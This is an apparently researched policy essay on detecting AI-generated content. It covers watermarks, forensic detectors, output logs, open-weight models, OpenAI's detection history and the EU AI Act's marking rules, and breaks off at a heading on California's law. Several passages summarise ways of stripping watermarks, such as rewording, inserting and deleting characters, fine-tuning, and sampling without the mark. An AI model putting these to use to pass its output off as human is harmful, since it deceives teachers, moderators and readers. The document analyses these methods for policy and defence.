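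Watermarks have an advantage because the developer can choose the false positive rate in advance, without collecting thousands of human essays to estimate it. The detector's numbers come from a secret key unrelated to the writer, so a statistician can calculate how often unmarked text will reach a given score. Mistral has computer-checked proofs of its method's guarantees. The statistical calculation must account for repeated phrases, because a phrase that scores well by chance could give a passage a high score if it appears 20 times. Sander and colleagues avoid this by counting each repeated combination of tokens only once.

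Developers can make a watermark's accidental false alarms as rare as they like if they accept more misses. Even a 1% false-alarm rate may be low enough for a moderator who is only deciding which accounts to look at more closely.

### What the impossibility proofs assume

Some researchers argue that reliable detection is impossible in principle. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) derived a limit on any detector's performance, based on how much the range of AI text overlaps with the range of human text. They measure this with a distance that is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The share of AI text that a detector catches can't exceed its false positive rate plus this distance. If the distance is 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human text can catch at most 21% of AI text.

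The mathematics is sound, but the pessimistic conclusion holds only if the distance is small. For forensic detectors, that would require models to write almost exactly as people do. Models learn from human writing, but developers then train them further to be helpful and polite, which gives many of them a recognisable style. For watermarks, the developer creates the distance on purpose, and someone who holds the key can detect it even if the prose is otherwise indistinguishable from a person's. The limit threatens watermarks only after someone rewords the text. Sadasivan and colleagues argued that good enough rewording software would bring the distance close to 0 again.

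Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that even a small distance is enough if the detector has enough text. Suppose, by analogy, that one coin lands heads 50% of the time and another 55%. The best possible guess about which coin was flipped is right only 52.5% of the time after one flip, but about 94% of the time after 1,000 flips. More text will eventually reveal any remaining difference, though a difference half as large takes about four times as much text to detect.

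This reply depends on the samples coming from the same source and each adding new evidence. A moderator who has 500 posts from one network of accounts may meet those conditions. A teacher with one essay can't collect hundreds more like it, so the reply applies less well to teachers, whom Knott and colleagues used as their clearest example.

An experiment in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) supports the reply for watermarks. People thoroughly paraphrased watermarked text, and the detector still recognised it after seeing an average of 800 tokens, or about 600 words, with a false positive rate of one in 100,000. Human paraphrasers tend to leave some of the original phrases intact, and longer texts contain more of them. The method can therefore work on a long essay, but a social media post is too short.

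*Watermarks in the Sand*, by Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), proves that an attacker can remove any watermark without noticeably lowering the quality of the output if two assumptions hold. The attacker must be able to judge whether an altered version is still a good answer, and to make small random changes that often preserve its quality and can eventually lead to any other good answer. After enough changes, the result is one of the many good answers to the prompt and has almost no connection with the watermarked version. The proof applies to text and images, and the attacker needs neither the key nor any knowledge of the watermarking method.

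Both assumptions are plausible for an ordinary essay, because many essays answer the same question equally well. They are less plausible for a legal contract or a long technical argument, where small changes can introduce errors that the attacker can't recognise. The attack also takes time and computing power. An attacker who has a capable unmarked model may find it easier to use that model from the start.

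Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, is pessimistic, although he accepts that there are several partial solutions. The proof by Zhang and colleagues rules out a law that requires a watermark to survive every attempt at removal, but not one that requires a detector to recognise unedited output of a stated length, or output that people have edited lightly. Knott and colleagues asked for a standard between these two, a detector that withstands evasion methods already in use. OpenAI's 17% suggests that text watermarks in 2026 don't meet that standard by themselves.

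### Images and audio

An image watermark can spread its pattern across the whole picture, so part of it remains when somebody crops or compresses the file. An audio watermark can likewise repeat throughout a recording.

OpenAI tells users of its public checking tool that compression, cropping, noise or a change of format may degrade a watermark, and that an audio clip may be too short to check. A file may also predate OpenAI's use of marks, or come from a product that doesn't support them.

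Deliberate attacks remove watermarks much more effectively than accidental damage does. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) tested an attack on several kinds of image watermark without access to the keys or the detectors. Afterwards, even the most resistant scheme was detectable only 43% of the time. *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested nine audio schemes against 22 types of attack, and none withstood all of them. These results suggest that image and audio watermarks can't be relied on to defeat a determined forger, but most people who repost a picture aren't trying to remove its watermark.

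Signed metadata is hard to forge but easy to lose, so OpenAI also puts a watermark on its images that can still be detected when the metadata is gone. Suppose the metadata survives 40% of the time and the watermark 90%. If the losses were unrelated, at least one would survive 94% of the time. In practice the gain is probably smaller, because someone who sets out to disguise an image will try to remove both.

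Detailed reliability figures would matter more for image and audio detectors than for text detectors, because the public can already use the image and audio tools and may rely on them. As a condition of release, each developer could have to publish separate results for deliberate attacks and for the changes that platforms make to every upload, such as compression and resizing.

### Searching the developer's records

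Rewording a passage changes its words more than its meaning, so an output log that can be searched by meaning avoids the main weakness of a text watermark. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. They built a model to reword AI-written passages and tried several detectors on the results, with each allowed to wrongly flag 1% of human text. Rewording cut the share of AI-written passages caught by DetectGPT, a forensic detector, from 70% to less than 5%. Searching a log of 15 million model outputs for passages with a similar meaning found 80% to 97% of the reworded passages, depending on the test.

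That is far better than textGrain does after similar changes, but a log of 15 million outputs is small. A service that answered a billion prompts a day would produce that many in about 20 minutes. As a log grows, a human passage on a common subject becomes more likely to resemble an answer in it. If a million students ask a chatbot about the causes of the First World War, the log will hold close matches for many honest essays. The company could require a closer match to avoid false alarms, but then it would miss more reworded text.

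A log can also match writing that the model didn't compose. If a student writes an essay and asks a chatbot to correct the spelling, the log will contain the corrected essay, which is nearly identical to the student's own. The company could recognise such cases only if it had kept the prompts too, which would make the privacy problem worse.

Logs therefore seem most useful as a second check. Once a watermark check or a teacher has flagged a document, the company could search only the entries from the relevant weeks, which would reduce both the cost of the search and the number of chance matches.

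### Forensic detectors since 2023

For text, the best evidence from 2025 points against Knott and colleagues' expectation that forensic detectors would get worse as models improved. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors, Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero, and an open-source one built on RoBERTa, the model OpenAI had used for its GPT-2 detector. The passages, written by humans and several AI models, covered many topics and varied in length.

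The commercial detectors did better than the open-source one. Pangram's false positive and false negative rates were both close to zero across the models tested. Its performance largely held up on passages shorter than 50 words and on text processed by software designed to make AI writing look human, while the other detectors became less consistent in those cases. Jabarian and Imas also found that if an organisation caps the false positive rate at 0.5%, Pangram was the only detector tested that could meet the cap and still recognise AI text accurately.

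On these results, a good forensic detector beats a watermark on short or disguised text, where watermarks are weakest. It also works without the developer's help. This weakens the claim that only the developer can provide reliable detection, at least for 2025. But the test couldn't include later models, so it doesn't settle whether Knott and colleagues were right about the longer run.

A low average error rate can hide a high one for a particular kind of writing. Brinsa (2026), in *Moby-Dick Failed the AI Test or the Test Failed Moby-Dick*, ran Herman Melville's 1851 novel through the AI detector Pangram in blocks, and the tool put 44% of it on the AI side. This is one person's test, published on his own website, and student work rarely resembles a nineteenth-century novel. The book is also unusual because language models were probably trained on many copies of it. But the result shows that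 an error rate measured on modern essays and reviews doesn't apply to every text.

The same problem was much more serious for people who write in a second language. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tried seven detectors on 91 essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. The detectors made few such mistakes with essays by American eighth-graders. Many of the detectors measured how predictable each word was, and people with a smaller vocabulary tend to choose more predictable words. When the researchers used ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the false positive rate fell to about 12%.

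Those detectors are now several generations old, and later tests are more encouraging. In *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment*, Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024) built detectors for essays from the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam. The detectors were almost perfectly accurate and showed no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. In a technical report on Pangram, its makers Emi and Spero (2024) also found no such bias.

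Neither test settles the question for every detector. The GRE detectors were trained on the same kind of essay they were tested on, and Emi and Spero were testing their own product. The results still show that the bias came from how the early detectors worked, so a developer can avoid it. A regulator could reasonably require separate false positive rates for native and non-native writers, because a good overall rate could hide a large difference between them.

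A watermark detector doesn't have this bias. It compares the words with numbers from a secret key, and an unmarked essay matches them only by chance, however simple its vocabulary. But watermarking doesn't resolve Bologa's worry about people who use AI to polish their English.

### Combining the methods

In May 2026 the European Commission published a study of text marking it had commissioned from Giovanni Puccetti, a researcher at Italy's National Research Council. The study compares watermarks, signed metadata, logs, forensic detectors and structural marking, which builds the mark into the model itself. Puccetti judged each method by how well it identifies AI text, how well it survives editing, how consistently it works and how hard it is to forge. He also considered whether people could easily use each method and understand the result, and whether one tool could check text from every company.

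He found that the methods came close to meeting each requirement separately, but none met all of them. He traced much of the difficulty to a conflict between surviving edits and resisting forgery. If a watermark survives small changes, someone can insert "not" into a harmless answer and publish dangerous advice that still carries the company's mark. A digital signature prevents this, but anyone can delete the signature and leave the text with no evidence of its origin.

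A developer can use both a watermark and a signature, but a forger can still delete the signature and then alter the text while the watermark survives. A careful reader would therefore have to treat a watermark without a signature as weaker evidence, even though most honest copies will also have lost their signature.

Puccetti therefore suggested watermarks and metadata for general chatbots, with logs and forensic detectors as possible additions. For sensitive documents, such as AI-written medical reports, he suggested signed metadata. A hospital can keep the original file, and checking that nobody has altered the text matters more to it than recognising a paraphrase.

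## Models whose developers do not take part

A rule requiring a detector before release affects only the developers who follow it. If nine in ten AI-written essays come from services that mark their text, and a detector recognises 80% of the marked essays, schools would catch 72% of all AI-written essays. That would be very useful to schools, but a government running a covert propaganda campaign can choose a model that doesn't mark its text, and the same detector will catch none of its posts.

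### Why open-weight models are the hard case

Most text watermarks change how software draws each token from the probabilities that the model's weights produce. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone who has the weights can draw from those probabilities with software that adds no watermark. That person doesn't need to find the watermark's key or edit the finished text. Signed metadata has the same weakness, because the user's own software writes the file.

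The developer can't recall the weights either, so if a legislature adopted the rule next year, every unmarked model that people have already downloaded would still work.

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an index of benchmark results. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights a month earlier, and it will keep growing until somebody releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the typical gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the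 tasks that models can complete.

Even a much larger gap would do little to help a detector, because benchmarks measure the hardest work a model can do, and a school essay or a fake product review requires far less. Knott and colleagues thought in 2023 that AI text and images could already pass as human work, so someone who wants to deceive people can use an open model that is several years old.

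### Can the rule reach open models anyway?

Knott and colleagues gave four reasons to think that their rule could still work for open models.

They observed that most open models are modified versions of a few well-known ones, so a regulator could concentrate on those. The field still seems concentrated. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists ten important open-weight releases between January 2025 and August 2026, nine from Chinese companies and one, gpt-oss, from OpenAI. A European or American regulator would need the cooperation of only a handful of developers, but most of them are abroad, and people can download a file from anywhere. The argument also assumes that a modified model keeps the original's mark, which it won't if the mark was only in the surrounding software.

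They also suggested that the original developer could use a licence that requires anyone who modifies the model to keep it detectable. This should work fairly well on a company that sells a product, because it has customers and assets to lose, but it won't stop a fraudster. The developer would also struggle to discover breaches, since it can't tell which model wrote unwatermarked text.

They also hoped that developers could make the marking code hard to remove by obfuscating it, which means writing it to be difficult to understand or change. This is the weakest of the four replies, at least for text, because a user can run the weights with different software instead of removing the code.

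Finally, Knott and colleagues argued that enforcers will notice any open model with many users. This argument is more convincing. The largest open models need more powerful computers than most people own, so many users reach them through a website, and a regulator can find a popular website as easily as its users can. Srinivasan likewise suggested that policymakers might leave private use alone and place the duty on firms that offer open models to the public. Knott and colleagues conceded that small groups, such as state-sponsored propagandists, would be harder to find and would ignore the law, and they left those cases to ordinary police work.

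### Putting the watermark into the weights

If the watermark were built into a model's weights, users could not avoid it just by running the model with ordinary software. This is easier to do for images. *Visual Watermarking in the Era of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes Stable Signature, a 2023 method that trains the watermark into the decoder, the part of an image model that produces the final picture. Anyone who runs the model unmodified gets marked pictures, although a user with an unmarked decoder could presumably swap it in.

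Srinivasan wrote in January 2024 that nobody knew whether developers could build text models with a watermark that users couldn't easily remove. Researchers have since built several watermarks that work well on the unmodified model. In distillation, the developer trains the model to imitate the probabilities that a watermark would have produced, for example one that favours the tokens on a green list. Other methods edit the weights directly.

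*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) edits only a model's last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each token. The edit raises the scores of certain tokens, chosen according to the meaning of the preceding text. A paraphrase keeps most of the meaning, so much of the signal survives. After another model had reworded the text, the detector still recognised 91% of passages from one marked model and 79% from another, at a false positive rate of 1%.

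The harder problem is that people download open models to change them. Gloaguen and colleagues counted almost 200,000 modified models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, with more than 200 million downloads. Some people compress a model by storing each weight less precisely, so it fits on a smaller computer. Others fine-tune a model by training it further on their own material, or merge two models by averaging their weights. Few are trying to remove a watermark, but they may do so by accident.

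The table shows how much marked text remained detectable after such changes. It includes results from *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026). Before the changes, detectors recognised about 98% or more of the general text these models wrote.

| Change to the model | Watermark | False positive rate | Still detected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
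| Compression to 4 bits per weight | Distilled green list | 5% | 98–99% | Gloaguen and colleagues |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | Distilled green list | 5% | 50% | Gloaguen and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning of all weights on web text | Distilled green list | 5% | 22% | Gloaguen and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning on German or mathematics, tested on the same subject | Distilled green list | 1% | 15–25% | Scharff and colleagues |
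| Fine-tuning to follow instructions, tested on news text | OpenStamp | 1% | 100% | Bakshi and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions, tested on answers | OpenStamp | 1% | 70% | Bakshi and colleagues |

Compression does little harm to the watermark because it is meant to keep the model's behaviour the same. Fine-tuning does more harm, especially in text on the subject of the new training. A company that adapts a model to write German may therefore lose the watermark in the German text it publishes. OpenStamp's 70% on answers matters more than its 100% on news text, since people mostly use chatbots to answer requests. The distilled green list fell to 9% in the same test. An older method reached 71%, but it adds a separate component to the model that a user can disable.

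Developers can prepare a watermark for some of these changes. At each training step, Scharff and colleagues temporarily merged their model with the unmarked original and trained it so that the merged version would still carry the watermark. For one common merging method, this raised later detection rates by 25 percentage points on average, and by up to 51. They tested the approach on several realistic combinations, such as a model specialized in German merged with one specialized in mathematics. The improvement matters because Hugging Face hosts more than 40,000 merged models, but the fine-tuning that produced the specialized models had already weakened the watermark considerably.

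People can also remove a watermark deliberately. To test this, Bakshi and colleagues trained marked models on about 60 million more tokens of web text. The training weakened every watermark they tested, though OpenStamp held up best. A cruder attack, erasing the last layer and training a new one on 800 million tokens, failed because the model still wrote far less fluently than before. Removing a watermark therefore takes some skill and computing time, which would deter a pupil but not an intelligence agency.

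OpenStamp works only if the developer keeps the original weights secret, so it can't protect a model whose unmarked weights are already public. Its detector must run the model on every text it checks, and unlike with an ordinary watermark, nobody can calculate its false positive rate in advance. Most of this research used models with eight billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the leading ones.

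A developer could thus show a regulator that its detector recognises the model as published, but not that it will recognise every modified version people make. A regulator that insisted on the second would in effect ban open-weight text models. That would be a loss, because people use open models for work that no company offers as a service. Mozilla gives the example of East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a small model that runs on a phone without a signal. It would be more reasonable to test the published model and a few common modifications, and accept that coverage will be incomplete.

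### Detection without the developer's help

A platform can itself try to recognise AI content that the developer has not marked. Deezer, a French music streaming service, does this with its own detection tool. Paste Magazine reported in *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* that by July 2026, half of new uploads were fully AI-generated. 송 (2026) reported in *Deezer, 하루 9만 곡 밀려드는 AI 음악 검색서 지운다* that by October, Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 such tracks a day, but they accounted for only 1–3% of listening.

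*AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer had by then kept more than 42 million AI tracks out of its recommendations and labelled over 14 million albums. Deezer also promised to add a setting before the end of 2026 that lets users remove AI music from their search results. The low share of listening may mean that keeping the tracks out of recommendations works, or that few people want to hear them.

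Listeners seem to need help recognising AI-generated music. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that 74% of streaming users in an eight-country survey didn't think they had any fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while Deezer's data showed that 57% of people had some. If the two groups were alike, at least 31% of users would have had AI music in their playlists without realising it.

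Deezer shows that a platform can label AI content on a large scale without waiting for every developer to cooperate. It is well placed to do this because every track passes through its upload system, so detection doesn't depend on a listener becoming suspicious. But its totals count only the tracks its tool flagged, so they can't be used to tell how many AI tracks it missed or how many human musicians lost recommendations by mistake. The tool also looks only for fully AI-generated music, while 80% of the people surveyed wanted labels on AI-assisted music too.

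Young and colleagues speculate that Microsoft's own forensic detectors for images and video are about 95% accurate when the content comes from a generator the detector's builders already know and nobody has altered it to avoid detection. They cite research in which ready-made image detectors did much worse on difficult test sets, where more than 30% of the images they flagged as AI-generated were real. Images in which AI has changed only one part are also harder to detect. So is fake speech, because languages, accents and recording quality vary so much.

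An advantage of open-weight models is that anyone can download them and generate as many examples as they need to train a detector, so they quickly become known generators. A developer could speed this up by giving detector builders a large set of sample output before the launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. That seems a sensible way to apply the 2023 proposal to open models, since the proposal doesn't require a watermark. The detector would still need updating as people fine-tuned the model.

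The second condition, that people do not try to avoid detection, is more of a problem. Young and colleagues call forensic detectors the main defence when someone uses an open model to deceive, but people who do this try to avoid detection. In research they cite, sophisticated attacks often reduced the share of deepfakes that some detectors caught to below 70%, and sometimes to below 30%. Training can help. After Microsoft trained a detector on images that attackers had altered to fool it, one kind of attack succeeded 2% of the time, down from 41%. But the next attacker may use a different method, and Young and colleagues expect the contest between attackers and detectors to continue indefinitely.

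### Everyday content and determined deceivers

Whether incomplete coverage is enough depends on what a detector is for. Srinivasan thought policymakers could realistically aim to identify most AI content by making evasion inconvenient for all but the most sophisticated people. He expected watermarks to be of little use during an election or a disaster, when people who want to mislead the public can choose an unmarked model.

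Detection tools can still identify everyday content when some developers don't take part, because most people use whichever model is popular and convenient. Each additional developer that takes part makes more of this content recognisable, even if others refuse. Knott and colleagues relied on the same pattern when they argued that a tool covering the most common generators would give "reasonable coverage". Determined deceivers can still avoid detection, since they need only one good unmarked model and several are already available.

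Knott and colleagues wanted the rule partly to help teachers and partly to protect democracies from disinformation. The argument about teachers holds up well, because many pupils will paste an answer from a well-known chatbot. The argument about disinformation is much weaker where the campaign has a skilled organiser, who can use a model whose developer does not take part. A moderator facing such a campaign will need forensic detectors and evidence about the accounts involved, whatever the developers of popular models do.

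Detection tools could also come to cover less everyday content. If schools begin to check for watermarks, somebody can set up a website that runs an open model and advertise its essays as undetectable. Pupils would need no technical skill to use it. Regulators who want to protect classrooms should therefore focus more on people who sell access to models than on people who download them.

Young and colleagues warn that the more reliable a detector becomes, the more people will believe it when it misses a fake. A propagandist with an unmarked model could benefit from the trust the detector earned on ordinary content. When a tool finds nothing, it should therefore display which models it can recognise.

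## What developers did voluntarily and what the law now requires

Marks can make everyday AI content recognisable only if the developers of popular models add them and provide a way to read them. GPAI predicted in 2023 that some companies would not provide a detector unless the law made them. OpenAI's record is probably the best test of that prediction, because the company runs one of the most widely used chatbots and has publicly explained many of its decisions. Until August 2026, neither the EU nor California required it to mark or detect AI content.

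### OpenAI's classifier of January 2023

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without giving the public a way to recognise its text. Two months later it released a free forensic detector, described in OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023). The detector was a language model that OpenAI had trained on pairs of passages about the same topic, one by a person and one by an AI model. OpenAI included text from other organisations' models because it wanted the tool to recognise AI writing in general.

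The classifier performed poorly on a "challenge set" of English texts. It caught 26% of the AI-written passages and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones, even though OpenAI had set the threshold to limit false accusations. If a university checked 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by a chatbot, and the tool performed as it did in that test, it would flag 26 chatbot essays and 81 human ones. About three in four accused students would be innocent.

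OpenAI told people not to use the classifier as their main evidence. It was very unreliable on passages under 1,000 characters, did much worse in languages other than English, and could be confidently wrong about writing that differed from its training data. The company said it wanted to learn whether imperfect detectors were useful. On 20 July 2023 it withdrew the tool because of its low accuracy.

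OpenAI built a detector voluntarily, but only after the launch, and it would have failed any serious test. OpenAI's 2019 detector had been about 95% accurate on GPT-2's text, so the later failure fits Knott and colleagues' expectation that forensic detection would get harder, though the two tests used different material. But the best commercial detector in Jabarian and Imas's 2025 comparison made very few errors, so OpenAI's failure doesn't show that the task was impossible. OpenAI did not launch another text detector until October 2026, when EU law required one.

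### The White House commitments

The day after OpenAI withdrew the classifier, the White House announced that seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had made voluntary promises about AI. In the full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to develop robust ways to show people when audio or visual content was AI-generated, using watermarks, records of the content's origin, or both. They also agreed to build tools to check whether a particular item came from their own systems.

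The promise did not cover text, and it had other gaps. It applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, which for images meant more powerful than DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator at the time. It also applied only to systems that a company introduced after developing its watermarking system, and it set no deadline for developing one. A company could release unmarked image models for five years while it worked on a watermark without breaking the promise. The promise also exempted content that people could easily tell from reality, and voices designed to be recognisable, such as the default voice of an AI assistant.

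Knott and colleagues criticised the promise for committing companies to a technique rather than to reliable detection. The criticism was only partly fair, because the companies could choose the technique and also promised checking tools. But they didn't specify how accurate those tools had to be or who could use them.

The White House's summary of the commitments sounded broader than their text. The Columbia Journalism Review quoted it as promising "robust technical mechanisms to ensure that users know when content is AI generated", which a reader could easily take to include chatbot answers. The Associated Press' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that the commitments didn't specify who would hold the companies accountable. A promise with so many exemptions is difficult to break, so keeping it is little evidence of how companies behave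 when detection is costly.

### The text watermark OpenAI held back

OpenAI was already working on a way to mark text when it made that promise. In August 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had debated a text watermark internally for about two years and that the tool had been ready for release for about a year. According to an excerpt in OODA Loop's *There’s a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*, one person familiar with the project told the newspaper, "It's just a matter of pressing a button," and employees wavered between the company's commitment to transparency and its wish to attract and keep users.

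The programmer Simon Willison (2024) quotes the *Journal*'s account of two surveys that OpenAI ran in April 2023. In a worldwide survey, people supported the idea of an AI detection tool by four to one. In a survey of ChatGPT users, 69% believed that technology for detecting cheating would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival didn't.

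The two surveys are consistent if most people want other people's AI use to be detectable but worry about what detection would mean for themselves. The 69% figure dates from April 2023, when OpenAI's public detector was the classifier that had wrongly flagged 9% of human writing in the company's own test, so users had good reason to expect false accusations. A watermark can have a far lower false positive rate, but few users would have known that.

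OpenAI gave its reasons in an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). The company said the watermark was highly accurate and could withstand local changes, including paraphrasing. But people could remove it by translating the text or having another model reword it. They could also ask ChatGPT to put a special character between all the words, then delete those characters afterward. The last method works on watermarks that use the preceding tokens to choose the next one, because the detector no longer sees the same preceding tokens.

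The company was also concerned that a watermark could stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language. It added that even a low false positive rate produces many errors across a large volume of text.

OpenAI was exploring signed metadata for text instead, because a valid signature produces no false positives. That would have been a weak substitute in a classroom, because text loses its metadata when a pupil copies it into an essay.

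### Images and audio

OpenAI moved faster with images. It launched the image generator DALL-E 3 in autumn 2023, and early in 2024 it began adding C2PA metadata to every image people made with it in ChatGPT or through the API. Later that year it extended the metadata to edits, so if someone added a Santa hat to a picture of a caterpillar, the file would record both the edit and the picture's origin.

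In May 2024, OpenAI also opened applications to test an image detector, starting with research laboratories and journalism nonprofits. In the company's own tests, an early version recognised about 98% of DALL-E 3 images and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of images not made by AI. It was worse at distinguishing DALL-E 3 images from those of other AI models, and wrongly attributed 5–10% of the latter to DALL-E 3. That error matters more to a regulator trying to establish which company's safeguards failed than to a newspaper checking whether a photograph is real.

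The public did not get its own tool until May 2026. That month, OpenAI added SynthID, Google's watermark, to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its programming interface, and opened a website where anyone could check an image for either mark. It extended both the watermark and the website to audio on 31 July. OpenAI described these steps as part of provenance work it had begun in 2024. Because it adopted a competitor's watermark instead of inventing another, one tool could more easily recognise images from both companies.

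Developers added metadata in early 2024, before any law in the EU or California required it, which is good evidence of voluntary action. The later steps are weaker evidence because, by 2026, the EU and California had both set 2 August of that year as the date from which companies had to offer detection. OpenAI opened its image checker to the public less than three months before that date, and almost three years after promising checking tools in July 2023.

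### Commercial motive and caution

Willison argued that when several companies offer good chatbots, a text watermark is ineffective and a competitive disadvantage, because a determined cheat will switch to a chatbot without one. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector* (2024) also said OpenAI was probably protecting its business. The survey supports this reading, since OpenAI asked users what they would do if a rival had no watermark. However, the answers show only what users said they would do, and OpenAI may not have based its decision on them.

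OpenAI's stated reasons were also sound, which weakens the commercial explanation. Other researchers have confirmed that rewording defeats text watermarks, and critics such as Bologa share the concern about second-language writers.

The best evidence is that in October 2026 OpenAI said it was extending its marking to text in the EU "to comply with the EU AI Act". The problems it had cited in 2024 remained, but the law had made marking compulsory and removed much of the commercial disadvantage, because competitors in Europe had to mark their text too. The technical and social problems therefore did not make a text watermark unworkable, although OpenAI may still have thought it unwise.

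OpenAI's choice to start with images doesn't settle the question of motive either. The company said in 2024 that audio and visual content posed higher risks. But marking pictures probably also drives away fewer customers than marking text would, since many people want to pass off a chatbot's writing as their own and fewer want to claim they painted a generated picture.

GPAI predicted only that some firms would not act voluntarily, and OpenAI's decision about text supports that. But Google was watermarking Gemini's text by 2024, well before the EU's duty began, so the fear of losing users does not stop every company.

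### What Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires

Article 50(2) requires companies that provide AI systems producing text, images, audio or video to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or ...". Their methods must be effective, interoperable (able to work with other companies' tools), robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. When judging feasibility, a company may consider the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

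The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Those already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission. A company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

Who enforces the duty depends on who built the underlying model. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, makes the European Commission's AI Office solely responsible for most systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, developed the general-purpose model inside them. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini fit that description. A start-up that builds a writing app on another company's model will usually answer to a national authority instead.

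The AI Office can demand information, inspect premises, impose fines and order a company to withdraw a system. When a national authority asks it to act, the office has up to four months to say whether it will. That is a long time for a popular image generator to keep producing unmarked pictures, and the investigation would come afterwards.

The regulation also makes the Commission responsible for assessing some systems before they reach the market, but only where EU law separately requires an outside body to assess them, as it does for certain high-risk uses. Article 50(2) does not require such an assessment. A company that launches an unmarked image generator breaks the law, but no official has to examine the marking before the launch.

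EU legislators have restricted launches more directly for a different harm, which detection does little to prevent. The same regulation prohibits companies from putting a system on the market if it will foreseeably produce realistic sexual images of people without their consent and lacks reasonable safeguards against doing so. It doesn't ban the technical ability to produce such images.

### What the Code of Practice adds

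The Code of Practice specifies which marks to use and who should have access to the detector, details that Article 50(2) leaves out. Signing the Code is voluntary, and around 190 organisations had signed by Anthropic's count. A company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the law. Enforcement is more predictable for signatories because the authorities will concentrate on whether they follow the Code, but signing is not conclusive proof of compliance.

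Signatories to the Code must carry out the measures it introduces with "will", and the authorities will monitor those measures. Measures introduced with "encouraged" or "may" are optional.

| Subject | What signatories "will" do | What they are "encouraged" to do or "may" do |
|---|---|---|
| Images, audio, video, and text in files such as PDFs | Add both signed metadata and a watermark | Record details such as the name of the AI system and the time |
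| Plain text of more than 200 tokens | Add a watermark | Keep a log as an extra safeguard |
| Detection | Provide a free tool that reads their marks | Add a forensic detector, and help platforms build detection into their services |
| Models that other firms build on | No separate duty | Build in a watermark, and provide a detector before the model goes on the market |

The last row contains the part of the Code that most resembles the 2023 proposal. Knott and colleagues wanted the organisation that builds the underlying model to provide a detector before release. The European Commission's Code recommends this too, but as an optional step to help companies that build products on the model. Pedreschi helped write both documents, so the difference probably arises because the Code has to follow Article 50(2), which applies to finished systems.

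In practice, the gap is small when one company builds both the model and the chatbot, because it must mark the chatbot's output anyway. It is much larger when a developer publishes an open-weight model without a product. Any company that turns the model into a commercial service must arrange marking and detection itself, though it may use a third party's technology.

The Code also restricts output logs, whereas Knott and colleagues thought they deserved more attention. A signatory cannot rely on a log alone. If it keeps one, it must record only outputs, let users control what is stored and for how long, and delete entries once they have served their purpose. These rules protect privacy but make a log much less useful for checking a two-year-old document.

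Detection must normally be free. A company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge very heavy users of an expensive tool, but not regulators, journalists, researchers, schools or civil society groups. This partly answers the cost objection, though a small company still has to pay for building the tool and for most of its use.

The Code also lets a company retire a detector only if it offers a replacement that is at least as good and can still read the earlier marks, so that people can check old content. A company that closes down without providing a replacement must give the detector to the authorities. Otherwise, one start-up's failure could make it impossible to identify millions of watermarked pictures as AI-generated.

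By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make it easier to check an item without trying every company's tool in turn. They can use a common method that lets other software send queries to their detectors, add a public signpost to the content that shows which detector to use, or join a shared detection service open to other signatories. The shared service closely resembles the aggregator in the 2023 proposal. It would also accumulate false positives from each detector unless the companies set their thresholds with the combined tool in mind.

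The Commission consulted industry, researchers and civil society while the experts drafted the Code, and OpenAI was among the contributors. In *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026), OpenAI supported the Code but asked for it to remain "flexible enough to reflect the limitations of current techniques". Flexibility is reasonable while text detection remains weak, but too much would let a company offer a poor detector indefinitely.

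### California's law

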